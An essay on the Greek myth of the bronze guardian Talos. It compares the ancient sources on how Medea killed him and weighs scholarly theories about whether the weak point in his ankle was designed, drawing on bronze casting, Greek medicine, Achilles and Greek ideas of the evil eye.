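# How Medea Destroyed Talos, and Whether His Weak Point Was Designed

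## Talos, Medea and the surviving sources

Talos is the bronze guardian of Crete in Greek myth. He runs round the island three times a day and throws rocks at ships that try to land. He dies when the Argonauts, the heroes who sailed with Jason on the ship *Argo* to fetch the Golden Fleece, reach Crete on their way home. In most versions Medea, a sorceress travelling with them, kills him, though in one version an archer does. Ancient authors disagree about what Medea did to him.

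Modern retellings usually make Talos a giant. No surviving ancient text calls him one outright, although Apollonius of Rhodes, whose epic *Argonautica* has the longest account of his death, compares his fall to that of a huge pine that woodcutters have left half cut through. The impression of size comes partly from translators. In the Greek, Apollonius introduces him only as "Talos of bronze", but E. V. Rieu's translation has "a bronze giant". Theoi's *Talos*, an online collection of the ancient passages, uses Rieu's version.

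Medea is the daughter of Aeetes, king of Colchis, at the eastern end of the Black Sea, where the fleece hangs in a sacred grove. She helps Jason through the contest her father sets him, puts the serpent guarding the fleece to sleep with a song and a potion, and flees on the *Argo* after Jason swears to marry her. In Apollonius, Jason kills her brother Apsyrtus during the escape. In Apollodorus's *Library*, a handbook of myth that James George Frazer translated in 1921, Medea kills Apsyrtus herself, cuts him up and throws the pieces into the sea, so that her father falls behind while he gathers them. She is Jason's wife by the time the ship nears Crete. Later she persuades the daughters of King Pelias to cut up and boil their father by promising that her drugs will make him young again.

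In Apollonius, the Argonauts want to land on Crete because they are exhausted and thirsty. A storm had driven them to Libya, where they carried the ship on their shoulders to an inland lake and lost two of the crew. Once they are back at sea, the wind drops, and they row through a night, a day and into a second night before they sight the island of Carpathus and make for Crete. At the harbour of Dicte, Talos breaks rocks off the cliff and keeps them from tying up. They back away, and would have gone on in pain and without water if Medea had not stopped them. After Talos dies, they sleep ashore, build a shrine to Athena, draw water and leave at dawn. Apollodorus also has them stay one night, but he leaves out Libya and gives no reason for the landing.

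### Ichor and the bronze race

Ichor is the fluid that Greek gods have instead of blood. The standard passage is in the fifth book of Homer's *Iliad*, where the Greek warrior Diomedes wounds the goddess Aphrodite in the hand and ichor runs out. Homer explains that the gods eat no bread and drink no wine, and therefore have no blood and are called immortals. The wound is painful but slight. Her mother wipes the ichor away and the hand heals. Greek doctors also used the word for the watery discharge from a sore, but that sense is unrelated to Talos.

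In both Apollonius and Apollodorus, Talos has ichor in his body, and it pours out as he dies. Apollonius compares it to melted lead. Talos's death is odd because Homer connects ichor with beings who cannot die, and neither Apollonius nor Apollodorus explains how someone with the blood of a god can bleed to death.

The bronze race comes from Hesiod's *Works and Days*, a poem of about 700 BCE. Hesiod describes five successive races: gold, silver, bronze, the heroes, and his own race of iron. Zeus made the bronze race, which sprang from ash-trees, though Proclus, an ancient commentator, thought that Hesiod meant the ash-tree nymphs. These people were strong and hard-hearted, loved war and ate no bread. Their armour, houses and tools were bronze because they had no iron. In the end they destroyed one another and went down to Hades.

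Hesiod says that the bronze race used bronze, but not that they were made of it. Apollonius makes Talos the last of that race, still alive in the age of the heroes, and gives him a body and limbs of actual metal. Talos's survival also departs from Hesiod, who says that the bronze race wiped itself out and mentions no survivor. Apollodorus reports that some said Talos belonged to the bronze race, while others said that Hephaestus, the smith of the gods, gave him to Minos, the king of Crete. The writer Jason Colavito, in *Adrienne Mayor Claims Talos as a Greek Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), argues that the Greeks were unsure how literally to take the metals. He cites Plato's *Cratylus*, where Socrates supposes that the golden race were good and noble men, not men made of gold.

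### The sources in order of date

No full account of Talos survives from before the third century BCE. The older evidence consists of pictures and later scholars' summaries of lost works.

Simonides of Ceos, a lyric poet who lived from about 556 to 468 BCE, told a story about Talos in a poem that is now lost. Its outline survives because ancient scholars used it to explain a proverb, the "Sardinian" or sardonic laugh. Paola Ruggeri's *Talos, l’automa bronzeo contro i Sardi* traces the story through three sources: Zenobius, a second-century CE collector of proverbs; the *Suda*, a Byzantine encyclopedia of about the tenth century; and the scholia on Plato's *Republic*, which are scholars' notes preserved in manuscript margins. In the *Suda* entry, which Sententiae Antiquae's *A Sardinian Laugh, A Sardonic Smile* gives in Greek and English, the people of Sardinia refuse to hand Talos over to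 Minos. Talos, who is made of bronze, leaps into a fire, then clasps them to his chest and kills them as they gasp. In Zenobius, Talos lives in Sardinia before he goes to Crete, and he kills many Sardinians, who bare their teeth as they die.

The Argonauts, Medea and the wounded ankle do not appear in these summaries. Their absence is weak evidence about the poem itself, because a scholar explaining a proverb about laughing had no reason to copy out the rest. Ruggeri also suspects that the story reached Zenobius through an Alexandrian scholar of the third century BCE, which would put one more stage between Zenobius and Simonides.

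Sophocles, the Athenian playwright of the fifth century BCE, included Talos in his play *Daedalus*, of which very little survives. APGRD's *Sophocles' Daedalus*, an entry in Oxford's archive of ancient drama in performance, classes it as probably a satyr drama, a burlesque with a chorus of satyrs. The scholia, or marginal notes, on Plato describe how Talos burned his victims and add that Sophocles had something similar in this play. In his notes to Apollodorus, Frazer infers from a marginal note in the scholia on Apollonius that Sophocles also told of the fatal injury to the ankle. If he is right, that part of the story was told on the Athenian stage some two centuries before Apollonius wrote.

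In *The Death of Talos* (1977), Martin Robertson discusses three Athenian red-figure vases found in Italy, at Ruvo, Montesarchio and Spina, though the excavator of the Montesarchio vase thought it showed a different hero. The vases date from about 450 to 400 BCE, with some disagreement about the limits of that range. Adrienne Mayor, in *Talos, Pandora, and the Trojan Horse as Products of Technology*, dates the Ruvo vase to about 425 BCE, while Josho Brouwers, in *Talos, the bronze guardian*, dates it to about 400 to 390. On either dating, the three vases are the oldest surviving works that show Talos dying with Medea present. Their only words are a few painted names, so viewers have to infer the story from gestures and objects.

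A different Talos appears in the *Minos*, a dialogue that ancient readers attributed to Plato but most modern scholars do not. He is a man who tours the villages of Crete three times a year, carrying the laws on bronze tablets. The dialogue seems to be explaining the myth away, and it gives no account of his death.

Apollonius wrote the *Argonautica*, an epic poem in four books, in the first half of the third century BCE. The death of Talos comes near the end of the fourth book, at lines 1638 to 1688. This is the earliest complete account of the story that survives, and the only one long enough for speeches, scenery and a sequence of events. Apollonius was a learned poet reworking material that was already old, so where he differs from the vases, he may be following a version otherwise lost or may have changed the story himself.

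Apollodorus is the conventional name for the unknown author of the *Library*, a reference work that Brouwers dates to the first or second century CE. He summarises myths in plain prose and, where accounts conflict, lists them with "some say" and "others say". His short passage on Talos (1.9.26) gives three different deaths in two sentences and names no author for any of them. The handbook's late date is therefore a poor guide to the age of these versions, and any of them could be older than Apollonius.

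Frazer's notes list several further passages, among them three lines in the *Orphic Argonautica*, a late poem on the same voyage, and a mention in Lucian's essay on dancing. The deaths that matter here are these four:

| Death | Source | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Evil eye: Medea bewitches his eyes from the ship, and he grazes his ankle on a rock | Apollonius | *Argonautica* 4.1638–1688 |
| Drugs: Medea drives him mad | Apollodorus | *Library* 1.9.26 |
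| False promise: Medea says she will make him immortal, then draws out a nail | Apollodorus | *Library* 1.9.26 |
| Arrow: Poeas, one of the Argonauts, shoots him in the ankle | Apollodorus | *Library* 1.9.26 |

### Hesiod does not mention Talos

Many modern accounts date Talos much earlier than any of these sources. Most rely on Mayor, a historian of science at Stanford who helped popularise him as an ancient robot. Stanford News' *Stanford researcher examines earliest concepts of artificial intelligence, robots in ancient myths* (2019) states that the story of Talos was "first mentioned around 700 B.C. by Hesiod". In Rorotoko's *Gods and Robots* (2019), Mayor goes further and credits Hesiod with detailing "the inner workings and power source" of the bronze Talos. Her article on Talos, Pandora and the Trojan Horse again names Hesiod as the first to describe him, but the reference reads "Hesiod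 Works and Days REF", with a placeholder where the line number should be.

No line of *Works and Days* can be cited for Talos. The relevant passage, lines 143 to 155, describes the bronze race, a whole people who "left no name", and does not mention a guardian of Crete, a vein, ichor or Hephaestus. In the article that Colavito was answering, Mayor traced the story to Homer instead. Colavito replied that as far as he knew Homer does not mention Talos, and that the oldest references he knew of were pictures of Talos's death from the fifth century BCE. The story was probably misattributed to Hesiod because Apollonius counts Talos among the bronze race, which Hesiod describes. Pandora may have added to the confusion, since Mayor discusses her together with Talos and she does appear in *Works and Days*, where Hephaestus makes her on the orders of Zeus.

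It is harder to say who did mention Talos first. Pausanias, a travel writer of the second century CE, cites a family tree from the poet Cinaethon of Sparta, in which Talos is the son of Cres, the founding hero of Crete, and the father of Hephaestus. Theoi places Cinaethon in the eighth century BCE, while Colavito allows that he may never have existed. Even if the early date is right, only this genealogy survives from what he wrote about Talos, and it doesn't mention a bronze body. Simonides, about two centuries after Hesiod, is the earliest author known to have described Talos as bronze. Apollonius, more than four centuries after Hesiod, gives the earliest surviving description of what is inside him. The golden maidens that Hephaestus makes in the *Iliad* can be cited as evidence that Greeks of Hesiod's time imagined self-moving machines, but Talos cannot.

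The correction matters because the modern debate about Talos is largely about his insides. Apollonius and Apollodorus both give him a weak point at the ankle, the one place where he can bleed to death. Some modern writers treat it as a kill switch, a control that a maker deliberately builds into a machine so that someone with authority can stop it. Others treat it as an exploitable flaw, a weakness that the maker never meant as a control but that an opponent can use. Medea's promise of immortality also has a modern interpretation as manipulation, in which she gets Talos to act against his own interests by working on his wishes or beliefs, without force. The questions for the texts and pictures are therefore whether anyone designed the weak point and whether Medea manipulated Talos through something he wanted.

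## The weak point in his ankle

Apollonius and Apollodorus agree about the ankle and the ichor, but otherwise they describe Talos's body differently. Modern accounts often combine their descriptions, so it helps to separate them before asking where the details came from.

### Membrane and nail

In Apollonius (4.1645–1648), Talos's body and limbs are unbreakable bronze except at the ankle, where a blood-filled *syrinx* (a pipe or tube) lies beneath the tendon. A thin *hymen*, or membrane, covers the syrinx. Knierim (2026), in *The Bloody Syrinx*, translates the poet's description of this membrane as "the border of life and death".

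Apollonius mentions no nail, bolt or stopper. He doesn't say how far up the leg the vein goes, which ankle it is in, or whether Talos has other veins. The vein opens when Talos, heaving up boulders to keep the ship away, catches his ankle on a sharp point of rock. According to the notes in Dickinson College Commentaries, the Greek literally means that he brought the ankle near the rock, so a graze is enough. Apollonius is a little inconsistent about what the vein contains. He calls it "bloody" when he first describes it, but about thirty lines later ichor comes out.

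Apollodorus uses the ordinary Greek word for a vein, *phleps*. His Talos has only one, which runs from the neck to the ankles, and in Frazer's translation a bronze nail "was rammed home at the end of the vein". He mentions no membrane. The description is hard to picture because Apollodorus has one vein and one nail but writes "ankles" in the plural, and he doesn't explain whether the vein forks. He also doesn't say that the rest of Talos is unbreakable, a detail that comes from Apollonius.

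| | Apollonius | Apollodorus |
|---|---|---|
| Word for the vein | *syrinx* (pipe, tube) | *phleps* (vein) |
| Number of veins | He gives none | One |
| Position | Under the tendon at the ankle | From the neck to the ankles |
| What closes it | A thin membrane | A bronze nail |
| What opens it | A sharp rock, by accident | Medea, who draws out the nail |

The "single vein" of modern retellings comes from Apollodorus alone. In his version a nail closes the vein, and what somebody drove in somebody else can pull out. In Apollonius a membrane covers it, which is part of the body and can tear by accident. The modern reading of the ankle as a kill switch therefore relies much more on Apollodorus than on Apollonius.

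### The bolt in Sophocles

Ancient readers already had trouble with the word *syrinx*. A scholion on Apollonius, which Knierim quotes in Greek, explains that Talos had a *syrinx* on his ankle with a membrane around it, and that the word means the *perone*, a pin or bolt.

This is a poor explanation of Apollonius. A bolt full of blood makes no sense, and a bolt under a membrane would only do what the membrane already does. The scholiast was probably thinking of another version, in which a bolt closed the vein, and reading it into Apollonius's line. The scholia support that guess, because they next discuss Sophocles, in whose play the bolt was Talos's fated weak point.

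The scholiast mentions fate, which neither Apollonius nor Apollodorus does. If the scholiast reports the play correctly, Sophocles presented Talos as fated to die through his ankle. The note, as Knierim describes it, doesn't indicate whether anyone in the play was responsible for putting the bolt there.

The note is weak evidence for a lost play, but some scholars also see a bolt or nail at the ankle on Athenian vases of the same period. If they are right, the nail was already part of the story in the fifth century BCE, and Apollonius may well have known about it and left it out.

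Any explanation of the weak point must therefore account for the long vein, the nail, the choice of the ankle, and the membrane that Apollonius describes instead of the nail. Each of the four main proposals explains some of these details better than others.

### Cook and the bronze foundry

In *The Sun as a Bronze Man* (1914), part of his large study of Zeus, the British classicist A. B. Cook proposed that the vein and the nail go back to the way Greeks cast bronze statues. He mainly wanted to show that Talos was a sun god, and he gives the casting theory one cautious paragraph, writing that it is "tempting" and that "one may suspect" the connection.

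The technique is hollow casting by the lost-wax method. According to the Metropolitan Museum of Art, founders needed it because large figures can't be cast solid in bronze, so a solid wax model only works for very small ones. In Cook's description, sculptors make a rough model in clay or plaster, which serves as the core, then coat it with wax and work the wax until every detail is right. They cover the wax with a thin slip of finely powdered pottery, then with thicker and coarser layers to form an outer mould. Bronze rods half an inch square run through the wax into the core and stick out on the other side. The founders then heat the whole mass in a furnace, or lower it into a pit with a fire at the bottom. The wax melts and runs out through holes in the mould, while the rods hold the core and the mould apart. The founders pour molten bronze through a hole in each foot to fill the gap left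 by the wax. When the metal has cooled, they chip away the outer mould, cut the ends of the rods smooth and take the core out through the soles of the feet.

The match is in the finished figure, a bronze man with a hollow running from head to heel, bronze pins through the metal, and an opening at the bottom through which hot liquid has passed. Cook thought the story of Talos's vein came from this hollow and its pins. He also suggested that the fiery pit might explain Simonides's story, in which Talos jumps into a fire.

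The match is loose. Cook's rods are scattered over the whole body, and the founders cut them level with the surface, whereas Talos has one removable nail at the end of his vein. The opening in a statue is in the sole, not the ankle. The whole inside of the statue is hollow, while Apollodorus describes a vein. Large statues were also usually cast in pieces. The Metropolitan Museum of Art lists the head, torso, arms and legs as typical separate pieces, so one pour of metal did not normally run the length of the body. The fire is an even weaker parallel, because the bronze man does not exist yet when the clay and wax go into the pit.

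Pollux, an ancient Greek writer on vocabulary, describes casting in a passage translated in *Pollux on Bronze Casting*. The wax melts in the fire and leaves many holes in the clay. This supports Cook's general picture of a figure full of channels and openings, but it doesn't explain why Talos should have just one.

Colavito, a present-day defender of Cook's theory, thinks that by the Hellenistic period, the three centuries after Alexander the Great, people imagined Talos as a cast bronze statue that could move. That seems likely enough for Apollodorus's version. Cook says the casting technique was used throughout the history of Greek art, so the dates fit, and the theory explains well why a metal man would have a metal stopper. But neither Cook nor Colavito can cite an ancient author who compares Talos's vein to the inside of a statue, and the theory doesn't explain the membrane in Apollonius's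 version.

### Buxton and bloodletting

Another explanation starts from Greek medicine, and Apollonius's wording suits it. Richard Hunter's 2015 commentary on the poem, which Knierim quotes, describes *syrinx* as a "medical and technical term", and Mayor takes it as a technical term for blood vessels. *Hymen* also had medical uses. The word for the melted lead in this line may also come from a doctor, since Knierim, citing the French editor Francis Vian, treats it as a borrowing from Numenius, a physician who wrote poetry.

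The classicist Richard Buxton connected Talos's ankle with a medical treatment in *Myths and Tragedies in their Ancient Greek Contexts* (2013). His argument, which Knierim summarises, rests on chapter 11 of *On the Nature of Man*, a treatise attributed to the Greek doctor Hippocrates. The treatise recommends opening a vein at the ankle to relieve pain in the groin and genitals.

Greek doctors of this school mistakenly believed that the "jugular" veins ran from the head down through the groin to the ankle. They also held that a doctor should let blood far from the pain but on the same vein, so they considered the ankle the right place to treat the groin. Aristotle records a similar account of the veins from a doctor called Polybus.

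Buxton uses this to argue that the wound has implications for Talos's sexuality and suggests an impaired ability to have children. Other texts offer some support for a sexual side to Talos. Knierim cites Ibycus, a lyric poet of the sixth century BCE, Athenaeus, and the *Suda* for traditions that include a Talos in stories of love between men, one of which credits him with starting the practice on Crete. But Knierim adds that these brief passages do not mention a bronze body or a great size. They may concern a different Talos, so they are weak evidence about the bronze one.

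The anatomical part of Buxton's comparison is more persuasive, and it fits Apollodorus at least as well as Apollonius. A vein from the neck to the ankles is close to what the doctors believed about the human body. To a Greek who had learned this scheme, Apollodorus's description would have sounded like simplified anatomy, with one vein instead of the treatise's several pairs. The parallel would also explain why Talos bleeds from the ankle rather than, say, the wrist.

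The comparison with bloodletting also has gaps. Doctors cut the vein to take a limited amount of blood from a sick person, while Talos isn't ill and loses all of his. Medicine has nothing corresponding to the nail. Apollonius's medical vocabulary shows that he knew some medicine, but not that he had bloodletting in mind, because these were the words available to a poet describing a vein under thin skin.

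### Achilles, who was also wounded in the ankle

Most readers will think first of Achilles, the Greek hero of the Trojan War who, in the familiar story, could be wounded only in the heel. In *Achilles' heel?*, Brouwers compares him directly with Talos. The two are more alike than the English word "heel" suggests, because ancient authors also put Achilles's weak point at the ankle.

Barbara Carè, an archaeologist at the University of Lausanne, has argued this at length in a 2026 article in the *Bulletin of the Institute of Classical Studies*. As the magazine Horizons summarises it, the confusion comes from the Latin word *talus*, which meant the ankle bone. Its descendants in many Romance languages, such as Italian *tallone* and French *talon*, came to mean the heel, and medieval and Renaissance readers reinterpreted the Latin accordingly. Greek Reporter's *The Famous Achilles' Heel May Be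 a Translation Mistake* (2026) notes that Greek had separate words for the ankle (*sphyron*) and the heel (*pterna*), and that Apollodorus has Paris hit Achilles in the *sphyron*. Apollonius uses the same word when Talos grazes himself on the rock.

The resemblance between *talus* and the name Talos appears to be a coincidence. According to these reports, Carè is arguing about Achilles and makes no claim about Talos's name. Cook explains the name differently, citing the ancient lexicographer Hesychius, who says it means "the Sun".

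Colavito thinks the Talos story borrowed from the Achilles story. He calls the hole in Talos's ankle a close copy of Achilles's heel and takes it as a sign that this part of the Talos myth is late. The dates make that borrowing difficult to support. In Larson and Huang's *Achilles' heel* (2026), Carè points out that Homer never mentions Achilles being invulnerable or having a weak point, and that the story appears only hundreds of years later, around the time of the Roman Empire. According to Brouwers, the first author to state it explicitly is the Roman poet Statius, in whose *Achilleid* the sea goddess Thetis holds her baby son by the ankle and dips him in the river Styx. Statius wrote in the first century CE, more than three hundred years after Apollonius.

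Earlier in his fourth book, Apollonius tells a different story about Achilles's childhood, one that involves neither a river nor an ankle. Thetis tries to make the baby immortal by burning away his mortal flesh at night, but she leaves after his father sees it and cries out.

The wound in Achilles's ankle is much older than Statius, though. Brouwers describes a painted pot of about 540 BCE, now lost but known from a drawing, on which Achilles lies dead with one arrow in his back and another through his ankle. The Trojan ally Glaucus has passed a rope through the ankle to drag the body away, and Paris stands behind him with a bow. The painter makes the ankle wound the most prominent. A picture can't show whether weapons could hurt the rest of Achilles, but the arrow in his back suggests that they could.

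Sources attest Achilles being shot in the ankle before anything survives about Talos's ankle, but the first body known to be vulnerable only at the ankle is that of Talos, in Apollonius and perhaps already in Sophocles, if the scholiast is right about the fated bolt. Colavito's late date for the ankle is also hard to reconcile with his own *Adrienne Mayor Says Talos Was an Ancient Fantasy Robot*, which accepts that vase paintings from the 400s BCE clearly show a bolt holding in the ichor. It is quite possible that one story influenced the other, especially in the version where Poeas kills Talos with an arrow, but either could have been the source.

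Carè's account of why the ankle mattered may be more useful here than any theory of borrowing. She argues that a warrior without the ankle bone loses his footing, speed and agility, and that the Greeks praised warriors for how they stood and ran. Talos spends his life running round an island, so an ankle injury stops him running, whoever told the story first. Apollonius still calls Talos's feet "unwearied" as he sways on the rock, about to fall.

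### Wedding songs and panpipes

None of this explains the membrane. Two recent studies do try to, by arguing that Apollonius picked his words for their double meanings.

*Hymen* in Greek was also a cry or song at weddings, and the name of the god of marriage. Sarah Cassidy, in *Wedding imagery in the Talos episode* (2018), which Knierim discusses in detail, argues that the scene completes a series of wedding images in the poem's third and fourth books. In her reading, Jason resembles a bridegroom leading his bride when he takes Medea by the hand and leads her through the ship towards Talos. The gesture also anticipates Medea's second marriage, to Achilles, which in Apollonius will take place after death. Cassidy sees Talos as an Achilles figure, so his destruction bodes ill for both of Medea's husbands. The images help Apollonius connect the innocent girl of his third book with the murderous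 Medea readers knew from Euripides's tragedy.

Cassidy also finds ideas of maidenhood in the thin membrane, but the evidence of the medical writers makes this doubtful. Knierim cites Giulia Sissa's observation that surviving ancient medical literature does not discuss the hymen in the modern, sexual sense until Soranus in the second century CE, and Soranus denies that it exists. He was arguing against somebody, so the idea may have existed earlier, but nobody can show that it was current when Apollonius wrote. The meaning "wedding song" does not depend on this idea.

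Knierim, a classicist at the University of Illinois, interprets the other noun, *syrinx*, which is the Greek name for panpipes. A "bloody *syrinx*" can mean bloody panpipes, and he takes this as a pointed reference to Theocritus, a poet of Apollonius's own time who wrote about singing herdsmen. In Theocritus the Cyclops Polyphemus, a monster in Homer, is a lovesick shepherd who plays the *syrinx* and calms himself with song, which he finds is the only medicine for love. The poet Callimachus favoured the word for "thin", *leptos*, to describe the refined style he admired. Knierim concludes that Medea, who has every kind of drug and whose song in this scene calls up spirits of death, symbolically destroys the gentle Cyclops and rejects his cure.

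Knierim argues that the position of the two phrases, at the start of successive lines (1647 and 1648), "effectively rules out the possibility of chance". That claim is too strong, because Greek epic sentences constantly run over the end of a line, leaving a noun or adjective at the start of the next, and both phrases make complete sense as anatomical descriptions.

His better evidence is the verb "melt", which Apollonius uses when he compares Talos's ichor to melting lead. Theocritus repeatedly uses it for people who waste away from love, including Polyphemus. By Knierim's count, it appears only twice more in the *Argonautica*, both times in the passage in the third book where Medea melts with love for Jason like dew on roses. A poet this careful plausibly meant readers to remember that passage, and a link between Medea in love and Medea killing would suit Cassidy's argument as well as Knierim's.

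Knierim also argues that Apollonius must have introduced the membrane on purpose, since earlier versions had a nail. This is probably right if the evidence from Sophocles and the vases holds, but the poet's purpose may have been simpler than a reference to other poets. Somebody has to be close to Talos to pull out a nail, and in Apollonius's version, Medea never leaves the ship. He needed a weak point that could give way while she stood on the deck, out of range of the rocks, and a thin skin that tears against a stone provides one.

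## Death by the evil eye in Apollonius

Apollonius narrates the killing in fewer than forty lines (4.1651–1688), and Medea stays aboard the *Argo* throughout. He describes her spell and the wound in detail but says little about how the spell leads to the wound, so the order of events matters.

### Medea's offer and her veil

The crew are already backing the ship away when Medea speaks. She thinks she alone can defeat this man for them, whoever he is, even if his whole body is bronze, unless he also has everlasting life. She asks them only to hold the ship out of range of his stones until he yields.

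Medea seems to know very little about Talos. She doesn't use his name or mention his ankle. Apollonius described the vein to his readers a few lines earlier, but never indicates that she has heard of it. The only doubt she states is whether Talos can die.

The notes in Dickinson College Commentaries compare Medea's speech to an offer of single combat in the *Iliad*, though an unusual one, and suggest that she may be the true Homeric hero of the *Argonautica*. However, Medea makes the offer to her own crew, and nothing suggests that Talos knows he has an opponent.

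The men row clear, rest on their oars and wait to see what she will do. She goes up to the deck holding a fold of her purple robe beside each cheek, leaving the front of her face uncovered, while Jason takes her hand and guides her between the rowing benches. Knierim collects several explanations for the way she holds the robe. Matthew Dickie, in *Talos Bewitched* (1990), argued that she is protecting the crew from her eyes, and he found ancient parallels. Francis Vian thought that the veil also helped her to concentrate. The Italian scholar Guido Paduano, writing in 1970, stressed that people who practise magic need to set themselves apart from ordinary space.

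Dickie's explanation has good support elsewhere in the poem. Buxton points out in *How Medea Moves* that the people of Medea's city look away to avoid her eyes when she drives out to meet Jason in the third book. In the fourth, Apollonius says that the descendants of Helios, the sun god, are easy to recognise because their eyes flash rays far into the distance. Medea is one of them, so readers have reason to think her eyes are dangerous well before she turns them on Talos.

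### Songs, a look and phantoms

Medea first calls from the deck on the Keres, the spirits of death. Apollonius describes them as eaters of life and swift dogs of Hades, which roam the air and swoop on the living. She appeals to them three times with songs and three times with prayers. Then she sets her mind on evil and bewitches the eyes of Talos with her own hostile eyes. She grinds her teeth at him and, at the height of her rage, sends out phantoms.

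Medea's attack on Talos differs from her earlier magic. When she put the serpent to sleep in the grove of the fleece, she used what Buxton calls a three-pronged assault: she fixed it with her eyes, sang to the god Sleep, and sprinkled a potion over its eyes with a sprig of juniper. She had to stand close to do this. Against Talos she keeps the look and the song but uses no potion. Powers (2002), in *Magic, wonder and Scientific Explanation in Apollonius, Argonautica 4.1638–93*, regards this as a different kind of magic from everything she has done before, because she leaves aside the box of drugs she has relied on until now.

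A conference abstract, *Medea as Internal Poet in Apollonius’ Argonautica 3 & 4*, also traces how song gradually replaces drugs in Medea's magic, completely so by the Talos scene. Apollonius avoids *epoide*, the usual Greek word for an incantation, and tends to write *aoide*, the ordinary word for a song. He uses the same word for the music of Orpheus, the singer among the Argonauts.

When Talos gives way, Apollonius calls Medea *polypharmakos*, "of the many drugs", although she has not used any. Knierim, citing Marco Fantuzzi, notes that this is both the first and the last epithet she receives in the poem. It describes her reputation as a sorceress and is not evidence that she drugs Talos here, as she does in one of the versions in Apollodorus.

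Apollonius uses the verb *megairo* for what Medea does to Talos's eyes. According to the scholar Antonios Rengakos, whom Knierim cites, it doesn't mean "enchant" in Homer, and later authors usually use it of envy. Buxton's translation, "cast a grudging spell", keeps some of that sense. The verb and the hostile look that works at a distance are the main reasons for calling the spell the evil eye. Apollonius doesn't use *baskainein*, the standard Greek verb for casting the evil eye.

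According to Knierim, Dickie also finds the three Furies in the scene: Allecto, Megaera and Tisiphone, the goddesses of rage, envy and vengeance. The name Megaera is related to the verb *megairo*. Medea also behaves as if she had taken the Furies into herself. But Apollonius names only the Keres, so at most he implies the Furies.

### The outcry and the wound

Before anything happens to Talos, the narrator interrupts the story to call on Zeus, astonished that disease and wounds are not the only things that destroy us, and that someone can harm us even from far away. In the same way, he says, Talos gave in to Medea's power, although he was made of bronze.

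Apollonius describes the wound only after this. Talos is heaving up rocks to keep the ship out of the harbour when he grazes his ankle on a pointed stone. The ichor runs out like melted lead, and before long he can no longer stand. Apollonius compares him to a half-cut pine that shakes in the night wind and later snaps at the stump and falls. Talos too stays on his feet for a while, swaying, and then falls with a great crash.

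The position of the outcry is the best evidence that Medea causes the wound. Before the lines about the rock, the narrator has already presented the death as an example of harm from a distance and credited it to Medea, so the graze must be how her spell takes effect. Without that introduction, the death would seem accidental. This reading also makes the outcry slightly odd, because Talos does die of a wound. The narrator is astonished that someone far away could cause it.

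In Apollonius, Talos strikes his own ankle against a rock on the coast he guards, and nothing else touches it. Medea stays out of his reach and never speaks to him or offers him a bargain. Talos has no nail in this version, so nobody pulls one out.

### What the spell does to Talos

Apollonius says that the spell falls on Talos's eyes. He doesn't say what Talos sees, or that he feels dizzy or afraid, and modern scholars explain the spell's effect differently. For Powers, Medea concentrates an immense rage in her face and eyes, which befuddles Talos so that he loses his balance. Buxton notes that Medea paces, blushes and glances about for most of the poem, but when she practises magic she becomes still and takes control of how others move. Here her unflinching stare unsteadies a runner who never tires. Knierim thinks that Talos sees the phantoms and that fear of them destroys his courage.

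Buxton's explanation fits Greek magic well. He points to surviving papyri with spells for binding a person's movements, and to small lead figures that people twisted or pierced for the same purpose. He adds that the magician's stillness seems to be Apollonius's invention, since it is unclear whether real practitioners had to keep still. Buxton's word "composed" describes Medea's posture better than her mood, since in Apollonius she is grinding her teeth with rage.

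Knierim's explanation depends partly on *aidela*, a difficult adjective that Apollonius applies to the phantoms. Knierim translates it as "destructive/invisible" and Buxton as "dark". If the phantoms are invisible, it is harder to say that Talos sees them, unless Apollonius means that they are invisible only to other people.

In all three explanations, Medea's spell reaches Talos through his sight. Knierim calls Talos's eyesight his weak point, and Richard Hunter had already compared him in this respect with the Cyclops Polyphemus, whom Odysseus defeats by blinding him. In practice, Apollonius's Talos is vulnerable in two places, his eyes and the one thin patch of skin on his body. The spell works through his eyes and makes him stumble, but a bronze man would get up again from a stumble alone. He dies because the stumble brings the thin skin against a sharp stone. Apollonius doesn't say whether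 Medea planned this or was lucky.

Medea's spell disrupts how Talos carries out his task without changing what he wants to do. When he grazes his ankle, he is still lifting rocks to throw at the *Argo*, as he was before she began. She hasn't persuaded him to stop guarding the island or given him a reason to do anything else.

### Democritus and the looks of envious people

Some Greeks thought the evil eye had a physical explanation. The most important evidence is a conversation in Plutarch's *Table Talk* (5.7), written around 100 CE, which *Salient Features of Evil Eye Belief and Practice* (2016) summarises speaker by speaker. At a dinner given by Mestrius Florus, most of the guests laugh at the idea that a look can do harm. Florus replies that people should establish the facts before looking for an explanation, and that it is wrong to reject a fact because nobody can yet explain it.

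One of his examples comes from Phylarchus, who, like Apollonius, wrote in the third century BCE. Phylarchus, a historian, said that the Thibaeans, a people who lived near Pontus on the Black Sea, could make even healthy adults waste away by their look, breath or speech. Medea also comes from the Black Sea, though from its far eastern end. Phylarchus's account shows that an educated Greek of that century could report killing looks as fact, though it doesn't show where Apollonius got the idea.

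Plutarch, one of the speakers, then argues that living bodies constantly give off emanations, such as smell, voice and breath, and that the strongest stream comes out through the eyes. In his view, envy fills the body with evil, and the eyes draw that evil from the mind because they are close to it. An envious person's look then strikes like a poisoned arrow. Another guest, Soclarus, objects that some fathers have the evil eye, although they surely don't envy their own children, and that a handsome man called Eutelidas was said to have harmed himself by looking at his reflection in a river. Plutarch answers that people who have grown used to envy act on it without wanting to, most often with family and friends.

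At the end Gaius, the host's son-in-law, cites Democritus, the philosopher of the fifth and fourth centuries BCE who held that everything consists of atoms. According to Gaius, Democritus said that envious people send out *eidola*, or images, "not altogether unconsciously or unintentionally". The images carry the wickedness and malice of the people who send them. They attach themselves to the victim, stay, and disturb body and mind. Plutarch accepts most of this but denies that the images have life or free will.

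Democritus's general theory of vision explains why images could do such harm. He thought that people see because thin layers of atoms stream from the surfaces of things and travel through the air into the eye. A victim would therefore take in an envious person's images simply by seeing that person, without any ray having to leave the attacker's eye. Plutarch, by contrast, makes the eye the source of the strongest stream. Scholars disagree about how closely he follows Democritus. *Salient Features of Evil Eye Belief and Practice* reports that Dickie, in later work, treats Plutarch's account as a mixture of Democritus and Aristotelian ideas. Thomas Rakoczy sees a real difference between Plutarch and Democritus, since in Democritus the emissions come from the whole body.

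Much of this matches the scene on the *Argo*. Medea works herself into a hostile state of mind and sends out phantoms, which act at a distance on Talos's eyes. The harm shows in his body, though under the theory the images would also disturb his mind, assuming he has one. Apollonius's vocabulary is also close to that of Democritus. He calls the phantoms *deikela*, and a Byzantine dictionary records that Democritus used a form of this word for an outflow that resembles its source. The theory could even help explain the awkward adjective *aidela*, since nobody would see such images until they reached the eye.

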